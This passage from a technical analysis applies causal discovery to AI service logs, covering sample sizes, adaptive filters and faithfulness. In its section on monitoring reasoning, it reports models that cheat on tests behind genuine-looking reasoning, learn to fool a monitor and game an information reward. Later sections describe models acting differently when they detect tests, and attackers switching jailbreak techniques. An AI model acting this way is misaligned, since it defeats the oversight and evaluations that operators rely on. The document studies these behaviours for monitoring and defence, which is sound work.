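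Shuffling across the whole log also breaks the link between X and Z, which produces false positives. Swapping among only one to three neighbours barely changes the data, so the test loses power. In Runge's simulations, five to ten neighbours worked well. With fewer than 1,000 records, the test kept closer to its intended false-positive rate than the kernel-based tests he compared it with, and its power was as good or better. However, its running time rose more steeply with sample size than theirs.

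If Z is categorical, such as the model version, shuffling within each category gives a valid test without a search for neighbours, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Logs usually mix categorical and continuous columns. *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* (2023) adapts the CMI estimate and the local shuffle to mixed data, though Averin and colleagues still list such data as an open problem for tests that avoid binning.

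### How many sessions a test needs

The G-test makes the required sample easy to calculate. To exceed 3.84 in 80% of logs, 2N × I has to be about 7.85. With I(R; H) = 0.00317,

N = 7.85 / (2 × 0.00317) ≈ 1,240 independent sessions

If all the harm rates were 100 times lower, I(R; H) would be about 0.0000312 nats, and the test would need about 126,000 sessions.

Both logs would contain about 13 harmful outputs. If contamination made no difference, we would expect one or two of the 13 to involve a contaminated document, and the chance of four or more would be only 3%. With the effect in the invented log, we would expect about five, and the chance of four or more would be 83%. The power of the test therefore depends largely on the number of harmful outputs, while the harmless sessions mainly show how common contamination is.

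Williams and colleagues found calculator misbehaviour in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. If its cause were as strong as contamination is here, detecting the dependence would take about 36,000 turns. For a harm that occurs once in 200,000 messages, it would take about 2.6 million messages. A large service could collect that many in a day, but a small one might take years.

These figures assume the sessions are independent. If a user's searches keep returning the same poisoned page, ten requests from that user are closer to one observation than to ten.

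They also assume perfect labels, which matters much more. The purpose-built classifier described earlier caught 97% of harmful outputs and flagged about 16% of harmless ones. If it made errors at those rates with and without contamination, the test on R and H would need about 17,000 sessions instead of 1,240. With harms 100 times rarer, the test would need nearly 160 million sessions instead of 126,000, because almost every flag would be a false alarm. Even with a judge that flagged only one harmless output in a thousand, it would need nearly a million. Once almost all flags are false alarms, making harm ten times rarer multiplies the required sample by 100. For rare harms, an operator would probably gain more from having people check the flagged outputs than from collecting more traffic.

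### What each conditioning variable costs

Holding a yes/no variable fixed splits the log into two groups, and each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of groups. The table shows how much data it takes to test R against H when the variables held fixed are unrelated to both and split the traffic evenly.

| Yes/no variables held fixed | Groups | Sessions for 80% power | Sessions for five expected cases in each group's smallest cell |
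|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,240 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,520 | 9,800 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,880 | 19,700 |
| 3 | 8 | 2,370 | 39,400 |
| 4 | 16 | 3,040 | 78,700 |

The figures in the third column rise slowly, but they rely on the chi-squared approximation, which is poor when counts are small. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected cases in every cell. Here the smallest cell holds the cases that are both contaminated and harmful, and the figure in the last column doubles with each added variable. Shuffling within groups avoids the approximation, but a group with no harmful outputs still contributes nothing to the test.

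An analyst who assumes that contamination never lowers harm can pool the evidence from all groups into a single comparison, as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does. Pooling recovers most of the lost power, but it can't detect effects that change sign between groups, and detecting those was one reason to prefer CMI.

When the added variable is related to the suspected cause, holding it fixed also removes some of the signal. Testing M against H takes about 360 sessions without R and about 610 with R held fixed, because R already contains part of the information M provides about harm.

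Small direct effects are even harder to detect. Suppose a contaminated document also doubled the harm rate by a route that bypasses M, to 10% among compliant requests and 0.4% among the rest. I(R; H | M) would be 0.0008 nats, and the test would need about 6,000 sessions, including about 86 harmful outputs. Nearly all the evidence would come from the compliant requests.

Suppose instead that this direct route doesn't exist, but the log records M through a probe that is wrong 10% of the time. Holding the probe's output fixed removes only part of M's influence, so R and H stay related, again with a CMI of 0.0008 nats. A test on 6,000 sessions would report a direct link about 80% of the time whether or not the direct route exists, and more data would only make the false link look more certain.

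Multiple testing is a smaller burden. The strictest correction for 25,000 tests requires a p-value below 0.000002, and reaching it 80% of the time takes about 4,900 sessions for R and H, four times as many as a single test needs. But PC keeps a link only if every test it runs on that link finds dependence. If ten tests were independent and each had 80% power, PC would keep a real link only 11% of the time. The tests share the same data, so the true figure should be higher, but PC still deletes many real links when the threshold is strict.

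### Why no test works everywhere

With a continuous Z, more data doesn't solve the problem unless the analyst also makes assumptions. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that if a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, its chance of detecting any particular dependence is also at most 5%. This holds at every sample size, even if X and Y are categorical, as long as Z is continuous.

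A probe score shows roughly why. In principle, the score's tenth decimal place could determine both whether the document was contaminated and whether the output was harmful, which would make the two independent given the exact score. But no score occurs twice in the log, so the analyst can't compare cases with the same score, and the data look just like data with a direct link between contamination and harm.

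The theorem doesn't apply to the invented log, because M is a yes/no variable. Nor does it apply if the analyst knows the distribution of X given Z, as an operator would after assigning filter settings at random. Otherwise the analyst has to rule out some distributions, and each test does this differently:

- A local shuffle assumes smoothness, meaning that records with similar Z have similar distributions of X and Y. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves that sufficiently smooth distributions make such tests valid, and that in some cases they have the best power possible.
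- Shah and Peters' own test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It needs both regressions to be good. The product of their average squared errors in estimating the true means has to shrink faster than 1/n, so with 10,000 records and variables of unit variance, each should be well below 0.01. It misses dependence that averages out across values of Z.

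Smoothness is plausible for a probe score, since requests that score 0.71 and 0.72 are probably much alike. It is doubtful for *embeddings*, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent a text. Adding "not" to a prompt may barely change its embedding but reverse the prompt's meaning. Embeddings also leave each record without close neighbours. Splitting the range of each of just 20 coordinates in two gives over a million groups, so most sessions in a log of 100,000 would be alone in their group. Model activations have the same problem.

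The usual remedy is to compress the signal into a few numbers, such as a topic label or a probe score. If the analyst compresses the suspected cause, the only risk is that the test loses power. Compressing the variable held fixed is riskier, because whatever the summary leaves out can still influence both X and Y and create a false link between them. For example, an analyst who replaces each prompt with its topic assumes that nothing else about the prompt affects both retrieval and harm. The generalised covariance measure can use the full embedding, but the result then depends on how well a regression predicts rare harms from it.

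### Letting a trained model estimate the CMI

Counting also fails when a log has thousands of event types, because most combinations never recur. Hugo Math, a researcher at BMW, and several co-authors have tried to get the probabilities from a trained sequence model instead. A transformer trained to predict the next event from all earlier ones already estimates many of the conditional probabilities that CMI requires.

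*One-Shot Multi-Label Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Event Sequences* (Math, Schön and Lienhart, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that looks for the fault codes that caused a vehicle's defect. One transformer predicts the next code, and another predicts the defect from the codes so far. OSCAR uses the same D as above to compare the predicted probability of the defect just before and just after each code, then averages the result over sampled alternative histories. It reports a code as a cause if the code's average is at least 2.75 standard deviations above the mean for that sequence.

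The proof that this works assumes that events affect only later events, that an event's influence lasts only until the next event, that no hidden common causes affect the defects, that the transformers predict perfectly, and that faithfulness holds. These are strong assumptions, and Math and colleagues acknowledge that some are unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

OSCAR was tested on real vehicle logs with 29,100 types of fault code, 474 defect labels and about 150 codes per sequence. On 50,000 sequences, 55% of the causes it reported were correct, and it found 31% of the true ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 40%. OSCAR took under 12 minutes, while five older methods hadn't finished after three days.

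Those results came from unusually favourable data. Engineers define each defect label as a logical rule over the fault codes, such as "code 1 and either code 5 or code 8, but not code 10". The log therefore contains every direct cause of a label, but OSCAR still missed more than two-thirds of them. About 12% of the rules were missing from the answer key, which may have lowered its score. An AI service's log may not contain every direct cause of harm, because nobody defines harm as a rule over logged events.

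The reported causes can still be useful as leads. In *Neuro-symbolic rule discovery*, Math, Lorenz and Lienhart (2026) hid 20 of the rules and asked language models to reconstruct them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's top suggestion chose fault codes with 25% precision, which rose to 78% when the model was given the output of a similar CMI search.

TRACE, a related method, looks for the causes of events instead of defects, using a single sequence. *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* (Math and Lienhart) reports that TRACE beat the strongest alternative by more than 20 F1 points. It also proves that training a model to predict better lowers an upper bound on the error in the causal graph. *SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) combines the two approaches. The combined method scored 91% on simulated logs with 1,000 event types, but only 46% on causes of defects in individual vehicle sequences.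 Pooling the sequences raised that to 57%.

The bound is very loose for rare events. Math works through an example with 1,000 event types and a well-trained model, and finds that the error in the CMI of a typical event could be as large as 0.053 nats (his formula gives 0.070). But an event that occurs once in 1,000 steps has an entropy of only 0.008 nats, and CMI can't exceed entropy, so no cause of such an event could pass the theorem's threshold. The main simulation used a threshold of 0.00003 instead. The simulation's good score is evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Calculating the bound also requires the log's true entropy, which is known in a simulation but not in a real service.

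OSCAR can give the wrong graph even with a perfect predictor. In the invented system, such a model would put the probability of harm at 1.0% before retrieval and 4.0% after a contaminated document. OSCAR's test holds only earlier events fixed, and M comes later, so the test would find 0.0032 nats of mutual information and report R as a direct cause of H. PC would hold M fixed and delete the link, because R causes H only through M. TRACE's successor deals with this for causes of events by randomising the steps in between. Math argues that causes of outcomes don't need the same treatment, but the invented system is a counterexample.

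OSCAR's experiments also show that better prediction doesn't guarantee better recovery of the causal graph. When Math and colleagues lengthened the context from 15 events to 30, the F1 score for predicting defects rose from 90.6% to 92.6%, while the score for finding causes fell from 40.0% to 26.6%. The context setting also determines where in the sequence OSCAR starts looking for causes, which probably explains some of the fall. In another comparison, a smaller model with less training data did worse on both measures, so poor prediction does hurt graph recovery.

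Hidden common causes would produce false causal links even with a perfect predictor, because their effects do predict one another. Math presents two tests of robustness to hidden confounding, one that replaces random events with noise and one that deletes random time steps. Neither adds an unrecorded factor that drives two recorded events, which is the case that would matter most to an operator. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) uses the same kind of model more modestly. The analyst supplies the causal graph, and the model supplies only the probabilities needed to estimate the size of an effect.

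### Information in a model's reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some operators have a second model read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use information theory to analyse when reading the reasoning can help, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They assume that the prompt influences the reasoning, that both influence the output, and that the property of interest, such as cheating on a test, depends only on the prompt and the output.

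They define *uplift* as the gain in accuracy when the best possible monitor reads the reasoning as well as the prompt, and prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I(reasoning; property | prompt))

They also split the information that the reasoning carries about the output into two parts:

I(reasoning; output | prompt) = I(reasoning; property | prompt) + I(reasoning; output | property, prompt)

If the left side is zero, both parts are zero and reading the reasoning can't help. If it is positive, all the information may still be in the second part, since the reasoning might predict the wording of an answer but not whether the answer cheats. Positive information between reasoning and output is therefore necessary for a useful monitor but not sufficient.

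For rare harms, uplift can be zero even when the reasoning is informative about the harm. Suppose the reasoning in the invented system revealed M perfectly, and the monitor already had R. The bound would allow an uplift of up to 12.5 percentage points, but the actual uplift would be zero, because even compliant requests are harmless 95% of the time, so the most accurate guess is always "harmless". Accuracy is the wrong measure here because an operator would still want to know M, which identifies the 17% of requests that produce 84% of the harm.

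Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. A monitor may fail to predict from the reasoning what the model will do, or it may predict this correctly but misjudge whether it is misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy is at most √(2 × the sum of these errors). They expect misjudgement to be the bigger problem with current models, which aren't good at hiding messages in their reasoning.

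The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, trained on three tasks that could be cheated: coding problems with two visible tests, hard maths problems whose checker also accepted any negative number, and translations of mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, where the reward required only that the result compile. On the maths and Lean tasks, models trained only for task reward learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat in the answer, even though nothing had rewarded them for fooling a monitor. Adding a reward for fooling the monitor lowered its accuracy on all three tasks.

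Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for high I(reasoning; output | prompt), which requires no labels of misbehaviour. With this reward, the coding model stopped cheating, the maths model never started, and the Lean model cheated less but didn't stop. To see whether a model could game the reward, they trained a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and told it that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge model found explicit attempts at gaming in only about 1% of cases.

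How useful this quantity is to an operator as a warning sign may depend on the task. While the models were being rewarded for fooling the monitor, the monitor's accuracy and the information estimate fell together on the coding task, with a correlation of 0.84, and less closely on the maths task, at 0.48. On the Lean task, the correlation was close to zero. To compute the estimate, Anwar and colleagues generated 16 reasoning texts for each prompt and calculated the probability of each answer given each of the 16 texts. A deployment log normally has only one reasoning text per prompt, so the operator would have to rerun the model to get the other 15.

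## Theory on faithfulness in systems that react to monitoring

The PC algorithm deletes the link between two signals as soon as one test finds them independent, and it never tests that pair again. This is safe only under faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel each other out. AI services have many mechanisms designed to cancel effects. Filters tighten when attacks increase, engineers patch the cause of the last incident, and attackers look for ways around both.

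### Why exact cancellation seemed unlikely

Suppose a contaminated document raises harm by an amount a. It also makes a filter stricter by b, and each unit of strictness changes harm by c, a negative number. If effects add up, the document's total effect is a + b × c, which is zero only if a equals −b × c. The combinations that satisfy this equation form a surface inside a solid block of possible values, and a surface has no volume. If the probability is spread smoothly over the block, the chance of an exact match is zero. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, present this as a main argument for faithfulness. They add that the argument is no longer persuasive where there is reason to expect effects to cancel, as in a room with a thermostat.

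Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that we don't encounter systems by drawing them at random. Fractions also have measure zero on the number line, yet people use them far more than irrational numbers. Many living things survive because their internal effects balance. Sea slugs in estuaries survive large swings in salinity because two separate ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the overall ion concentration steady. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, so the survivors cluster around a balance that would be extremely unlikely under the standard argument.

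Filter settings probably have a similar history. The operator tightens the filter when harm rises and loosens it when users complain about refusals. The settings that last are the ones that roughly offset what the attackers are doing.

### Near-cancellation in finite logs

PC can err even when the balance is only approximate. For a log of any size, a real dependence can be too weak to detect. Zhang and Spirtes conclude that no sample size bounds PC's worst-case error rate.

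Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common such weak dependences are in random linear networks, drawing the strength of each direct effect uniformly at random between −1 and 1. In each network they found the smallest partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero. With ten signals, each linked to two others on average, this correlation was below 0.1 in nearly every network, below 0.01 in about 90% and below 0.001 in about 70%. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 in 80% of logs takes about 78,500 independent records, and detecting one of 0.001 takes nearly 8 million.

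PC doesn't run all of those tests, but the share of troublesome networks fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted just the tests on real links with small conditioning sets. They also checked whether the problem arose only with weak effects, which an operator might not mind missing. Requiring every direct effect to be strong helped a great deal in networks with only one route between any two signals, but hardly at all where many parallel routes connected the same two signals. An AI service probably has many parallel routes, because an attacker can reach a harmful output through retrieved documents, tools, stored memory or the prompt itself.

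If time stamps establish the order of the variables, the analyst can test each possible arrow while holding all the other earlier variables fixed, so cancellation between routes can't hide an arrow. In the example above, the direct effect a can be detected once strictness is held fixed, whatever the values of b and c. But Runge and colleagues' simulations showed that holding all the earlier variables fixed greatly reduces statistical power.

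### A filter that holds the harm rate steady

A controller is any mechanism that acts to hold a measured quantity near a target. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated several of them, and his simplest one translates directly into an adaptive filter:

harm = pressure − strictness

rate of change of strictness = k × harm

Here "harm" is the harm rate minus its target, so it can be negative. "Pressure" is the harm that attackers would cause if the filter didn't respond, in the same units. The filter doesn't measure pressure. It tightens while the harm rate is above its target and loosens while the rate is below, and k determines how fast it reacts.

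Kennaway set k to 100 per second, so the controller recovered from a sudden jump in about a hundredth of a second. The pressure wandered at random over about one second. Only the ratio matters, so the results would be the same for a filter that settles in a minute and attacks that change over an hour and a half or so. In a run of a million time steps, pressure varied 23.2 times as much as harm, which means that the filter removed nearly all of the variation. These were the correlations:

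| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness and harm | yes, in both directions | −0.002 |
| Pressure and harm | yes | 0.043 |
| Pressure and strictness | no | 0.999 |

(Kennaway's controller output is the negative of strictness, so his own figures for the pairs that include it are 0.002 and −0.999.)

The two equations make the correlations almost the reverse of the causal links. In the second equation, harm is proportional to the slope of strictness. Over a long run, strictness rises through any given level about as often as it falls through it, so its level doesn't predict its slope. The correlation between strictness and harm is therefore zero.

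For pressure and harm, rearrange the first equation to give pressure = harm + strictness. Then

cov(pressure, harm) = var(harm) + cov(strictness, harm) = var(harm)

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(pressure, harm) = sd(harm) / sd(pressure) = 1 / 23.2 = 0.043

This correlation is the fraction of the pressure's variation that gets past the filter. The better the filter works, the harder it is to see that attacks cause harm. Strictness equals pressure minus a very small number, so the two are almost perfectly correlated.

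Kennaway treats the correlation of 0.043 as indistinguishable from zero, because unrelated series this smooth often show correlations that large by chance. Mutual information doesn't help, because the series are Gaussian and their mutual information at any one moment depends only on the correlation.

### What PC makes of the filter

In PC's first round, strictness and pressure each test as independent of harm, so PC deletes both of their links to harm, although both variables cause it. PC keeps the link between pressure and strictness, although neither directly affects the other. An operator would conclude that neither the attacks nor the filter is related to the harm rate.

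A test of pressure against harm with strictness held fixed would have found the link. Write s for 1/23.2. The correlation between pressure and strictness is √(1 − s²), and the partial correlation between pressure and harm is

s / √(1 − (1 − s²)) = s / s = 1

The first equation implies that, at a given strictness, any change in pressure changes harm by the same amount, which is the strongest dependence possible. But PC holds other variables fixed only when it tests pairs that are still linked, and it has already deleted the link between pressure and harm.

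A longer log would make the result worse. The correlation of 0.043 is small but real, so a test would detect it with several times as much data. PC would then keep the link between pressure and harm. It would still delete the link between strictness and harm and store the empty set as their separating set. Because pressure would be linked to both but absent from that set, PC would draw strictness → pressure ← harm. The operator would read this as strict filters and harmful outputs causing attacks.

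### Faster sampling and better records

The obvious remedy is to sample faster than the filter reacts. Over short enough steps,

strictness(t+1) = strictness(t) + a constant × harm(t)

so once strictness(t) is held fixed, harm(t) completely determines the next value. PCMCI runs almost exactly this test in its final stage, even if its first stage has dropped the pair. On a fast log it should therefore find the arrow from harm to strictness that PC misses.

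The harm rate limits how short the log's time bins can be. If the filter settles in a minute, the bins have to be a few seconds long, and bins that short contain very few harmful outputs. A filter that adjusts using harm labels would have the same difficulty, but one that uses classifier scores gets a score from every request and can react much faster than anyone can measure harm.

Besides sampling quickly, the analyst has to hold past values of strictness fixed. When Kennaway reran the simulation with pressure that changed ten times faster than the controller could respond, strictness still had no correlation with harm, because it was a running total of past harm.

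That requires a log of the filter's settings, which the OpenTelemetry fields described earlier do not include. It also requires a good measure of attack pressure. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the records left out a tenth of the disturbance's variance. His published correlations imply that the partial correlation between recorded pressure and harm fell from 1 to about 0.14. By the same equations, it would be about 0.04 if half the variance were missing. Services usually have only stand-ins for attack pressure, such as the number of flagged prompts, so their records may miss more than half of its variance.

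### Assuming less than faithfulness

Another approach is to weaken the faithfulness assumption. Zhang and Spirtes show that PC needs only two parts of it. *Adjacency-faithfulness* requires directly linked variables to be dependent whatever else is held fixed. *Orientation-faithfulness* requires the independences around each trio of variables to match whether the trio is a collider. If adjacency-faithfulness holds, the data can be used to check orientation-faithfulness with the method described earlier, in which PC tries every candidate separating set and leaves a trio undirected if the sets disagree. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2006) builds this check into a version of PC called Conservative PC.

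The adaptive filter violates adjacency-faithfulness, so this check doesn't protect against it, but some violations of that kind are also detectable. Zhang and Spirtes give the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they don't. The bell is independent of each coin alone but depends on the two together, and no graph without loops fits that pattern. The shorter log from the filter contains a similar contradiction. Harm looks unrelated to every other variable, but it depends on pressure once strictness is held fixed. An analyst who ran that extra test would know that something was wrong.

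In the longer log the contradiction disappears, because the false graph strictness → pressure ← harm fits every independence in the data. Kennaway argues more generally that data from his controllers are faithful to some graph, but never to the real one. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, in graphs without loops and under mild conditions, a failure of faithfulness can go undetected only if the graph contains three variables that are all linked to each other. Their theorem does not apply here because the filter and the harm rate form a loop.

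Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer allow violations of both parts of faithfulness. They make PC more robust by combining it with GES, a method that scores whole graphs by how well they fit the data, and report that this helps even when faithfulness is only nearly violated. The combination would probably not help with the longer log, because the wrong graph fits that log perfectly.

### Arrows that reverse once the system settles

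Many logs record too infrequently to show a controller at work and capture only the state in which the system settles. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2023) analyses such records. A variable adapts perfectly if it responds to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. For example, if someone widens the drain of a bath while the tap is running, water leaves faster at first. The water level then falls, which lowers the pressure until the outflow equals the inflow again. Measurements taken after the bath has settled show no relation between drain size and outflow.

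Their main example is a chain of proteins in which RAF activates MEK and MEK activates ERK. They assume that ERK in turn dampens the start of the chain. In a well-known single-cell dataset, MEK and ERK showed no discernible dependence, although MEK activates ERK. A drug that blocks MEK's activity raised the levels of active MEK and RAF. The model with feedback predicts this rise, but a one-way chain can't explain it because RAF comes before the blocked step.

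Blom and Mooij then simulated data from that model, with and without the drug, and added a *context variable*, a column recording which samples had received it. They applied a simple method related to PC, which infers that X causes Y if the context variable is related to X, X is related to Y, and the context variable is independent of Y given X. The result was that MEK causes RAF, although in the model's equations RAF causes MEK. In the real measurements, the tests supported neither direction at the 1% level, but there was weak evidence for the same reversal. Blom and Mooij don't claim that their model is realistic, and one of the other drugs in the data had effects that neither model could explain.

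The same reversal can happen in an AI service. In the invented log, 10% of requests involve a contaminated document, the model complies in 17% of requests, and about 1% end in harm. Suppose a filter on retrieved documents holds the harm rate at that level. An update then raises the share of compliant cases that end in harm from 5% to 7%. To bring the harm rate back to its target, the filter has to reduce compliance to 12% by cutting the share of requests with a contaminated document to 2.9%.

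Once the service has settled, the harm rate in the log is the same as before, but the model is less compliant and fewer documents are contaminated. If other small influences also vary from day to day, the model version is independent of contamination given compliance. The algorithm would infer that the update changed compliance and that compliance changes how many documents are contaminated. An operator might also credit the update with making the model less compliant, when it actually made compliance more harmful.

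So a context variable for the model version doesn't prevent the error. Blom and Mooij's most direct remedy is to change an input and watch whether the signals return to their old values. If the only data available were collected after the system settled, the analyst can instead change a mechanism whose place in the system is known. If this changes signals that the inferred graph puts upstream of that mechanism, the system is capable of perfect adaptation. This second test works only if the analyst knows which step the change acts on, and a new model version rarely changes just one step.

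### Two correct graphs for one engine

*Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) treats these reversals as less worrying, using the example of the Watt governor, a device that regulates steam engines. Two weights on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. Over short periods, the speed of the engine determines the angle of the arms. Once the system has settled, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, which determines the angle, which determines the speed. PC would recover this second causal graph from measurements taken slowly enough.

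Weinberger argues that both graphs are correct, each at its own time scale. In a room with a thermostat, turning on an oven really isn't a cause of the temperature hours later. By this reasoning, attack pressure isn't a cause of the monthly harm rate in a service with a good adaptive filter, so PC correctly deletes the link.

The settled graph is reasonable to use if an operator plans to leave the filter alone. But it wrongly predicts what would happen if the filter reached its limit or a colleague switched it off, which someone investigating harm often wants to know.

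A later paper, *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025), corrects the usual account of the governor. The governor's more important function is to match the supply of steam to the load. It doesn't keep the engine's speed constant, since the settled speed still depends weakly on the workload. In the log of an AI service, the filter's strictness likewise follows the attacks closely, and perhaps the number of refusals does too, while the harm rate has lost most of its connection with them. This suggests that an operator might do better to look for the causes of strictness and refusals than for those of the harm rate. That search would show only which signals move together with strictness, and in Kennaway's simulation PC would still draw a direct link that doesn't exist.

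### Effects that change sign

Philosophers use *fine-tuning* for parameter values that have to match closely, as a and −b × c do above. *When Dependence Disappears* (2026) argues that effects can nearly cancel without fine-tuning. In many systems, the effect of one variable on another depends on a third, such as the system's phase. For example, predators might suppress prey growth in one phase but be followed by prey recovery in another. If the phase isn't recorded, a test measures only the average of the two effects, which may be close to zero.

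Suppose that an instruction to be brief lowers the harm rate from 2% to 1% under one model version and raises it from 1% to 2% under another. If each version handles half the traffic, the harm rate is 1.5% with or without the instruction, and PC deletes the link between the instruction and harm in its first round. The link is also hard to detect when the effects only partly cancel. If the versions split the traffic 60 to 40, the rates are 1.4% and 1.6%. If half the requests have the instruction, detecting that difference would take about 116,000 requests, about 20 times the 5,600 or so needed if the test held the version fixed.

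Still, the two effects have to be similar in size and the two states similarly common, so the argument shows that such cases arise more easily than exact cancellation, but not that they are typical. The article also states that exact independence is rare. When the log records the state, holding it fixed before deleting any link solves the problem but requires many more tests.

The article considers two other methods for cases where the state is missing. Adding time lags helps to separate effects that occur at different delays, but it can't recover a state that nobody recorded. *Convergent cross mapping* doesn't use independence tests. It checks whether the moments when one series had a similar recent history are also when the other series had similar values. The method relies on a theorem about deterministic systems, so it is poorly suited to a service whose traffic comes from thousands of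 users with their own purposes.

### Filters with fixed rules

Even a filter that never adapts can violate faithfulness. Suppose it blocks every output with a harm score above 0.8, and blocking prevents the harm. At any given score, the filter blocks either every output or none, so there are no blocked and unblocked outputs with the same score to compare. Blocking then tests as independent of harm given the score. PC removes the link between blocking and harm but keeps the one between the score and harm, so its graph wrongly shows the filter having no effect.

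Weinberger regards deterministic relations as the least worrying failures of faithfulness, because an analyst will probably notice them. Noticing them is easy with one filter and two columns, but much harder with several filters in sequence, each using scores that the log may have rounded or left out.

Recording the threshold with each decision helps. If the operator lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7, outputs that score between the two pass before the change but not after, so the logs contain cases with similar scores and different actions. But operators tend to move thresholds because something else has changed, such as a new wave of attacks, so the two periods differ in more than the threshold. Randomising the threshold would avoid this.

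### Patches and updates

Operators also act as controllers, but more slowly. In an example Weinberger discusses, a city improves its roads, expects more speeding as a result, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths unchanged. Road quality then affects deaths but has no statistical association with them. A company that launched a riskier browsing tool with just enough extra filtering to offset the added risk would produce the same pattern in its logs.

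More often, engineers wait for an incident and then fix it. This delay is useful because the effect is visible until the patch. If the log has hourly bins and the patch takes three days, a time-series method has about 70 bins in which the effect is not cancelled. But all of these bins come from a single incident, so the effect is confounded with whatever else changed that week.

A patch can also change the causal links, which violates the stationarity that PCMCI assumes. If contamination caused harm only until the patch, a graph of the whole log shows a weakened link that matches neither the period before the patch nor the period after it. The analyst can split the log at each change and analyse the parts separately, but each part then needs enough harmful outputs. For rare harms, this could mean millions of messages between updates. Updates also don't always reach all users at once. The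 three changes to Claude Code affected different parts of the traffic, so no single set of dates would have divided the log cleanly.

The analyst can add a context variable for each update and analyse all the data together instead of splitting the log. Blom and Mooij could assume that nothing they measured had caused their context variable, because the experimenters decided which cells would receive the drug before taking the measurements. But operators choose patches in response to earlier harm. The patch column is therefore partly an effect of the harm column, and an algorithm that treats it as an outside cause can draw the wrong arrows in the causal graph.

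### Users who change tactics

Attackers and filters adapt to each other. Suppose a new rule blocks role-play attacks, and the attackers switch to prompts in a rare language, which work equally well. The rule affects which technique they use, and harm depends on whether they use a working technique, but harm is statistically independent of the rule.

This has the same structure as a story that Zhang and Spirtes take from the philosophical literature. A dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and the explosion depends on his pressing the detonator, but the bite doesn't affect whether the bomb explodes. Only one causal path runs from the bite to the explosion, so there are no opposing effects to cancel, and the argument about exact matches doesn't apply.

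For the filter, PC finds the rule independent of harm and stores the empty set as their separating set. It then treats the technique as a collider and draws rule → technique ← harm, which makes harm a cause of the choice of technique. Conservative PC does better because it also finds the rule and harm independent with the technique held fixed. The two results conflict, so it leaves the directions open.

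The missing link between the rule and harm is correct in that the rule didn't reduce harm. But if an operator removed the rule as useless, role-play would work for the attackers again. To see that the rule blocks role-play, the analyst needs a column for the technique, and a new technique has no category until somebody notices it. The first days after a rule takes effect may also be informative, if the attackers need time to adjust.

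### Deliberate disturbances and models that notice tests

Controllers are easier to find by experiment. In the test for the controlled variable, which Kennaway describes, the investigator changes something that should affect a quantity and checks whether the quantity moves. If it barely does, a controller is probably opposing the change, and any other signal that moved at the same time is a candidate for the controller's output. An operator could send a known number of attacks through the service. If the log shows that the filter became stricter while the harm rate stayed level, the operator has found the control loop that PC missed.

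The controller has to be able to handle the disturbance. If the disturbance is too strong or too fast, it pushes the service into a state where observations reveal little about normal operation. The disturbance can also have side effects elsewhere. Kennaway points out that a candle placed near a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat turns down the heating. Similarly, test attacks could make a shared filter stricter for every ordinary user, and an investigator who didn't know about the filter might look for a direct effect of the attacks on refusals.

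A further difficulty with language models is that, unlike furnaces and steam engines, they may detect that they are being tested. Developers have reported signs that some recent models can do this.

Suppose the operator of the invented service plants contaminated documents as tests, and the model detects half of them and behaves as if those documents were clean. The measured harm rate after a contaminated document would be about 2.4% instead of 4.0%, and the estimated effect of contamination would be half its true size. If the model became more careful than usual whenever it suspected a test, the estimate could fall to zero or below.

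Logging which requests were tests doesn't solve this, because the model's behaviour depends on whether it classifies a request as a test, and it may misclassify both tests and real requests. The operator could also log an estimate of that classification, taken from the reasoning text or an activation probe, and condition on it. But the reasoning text may not mention it, and conditioning on a probe that is sometimes wrong removes only part of its influence. Making the tests look like ordinary traffic is more direct, but it works only as long as the model can't distinguish the two.

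## Theory on hidden common causes and incomplete logs

PC assumes causal sufficiency, which means that there are no hidden common causes. Logs of AI services rarely satisfy this assumption because much of what leads to harmful outputs happens outside the service. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops the assumption and draws fewer false conclusions than PC, but it often can't determine whether a link is causal.

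### What the logs leave out

| Missing from the log | What it can do | False link that PC may draw |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Hostile users write longer prompts and also steer the model towards harm in other ways | prompt length → harm |
| A shared attack campaign | One group plants documents and sends manipulative prompts from many accounts | contaminated document → flagged prompt |
| A silent change to the model or system prompt | Tool calls become more common on the same day that probe scores shift | tool calls → probe score |
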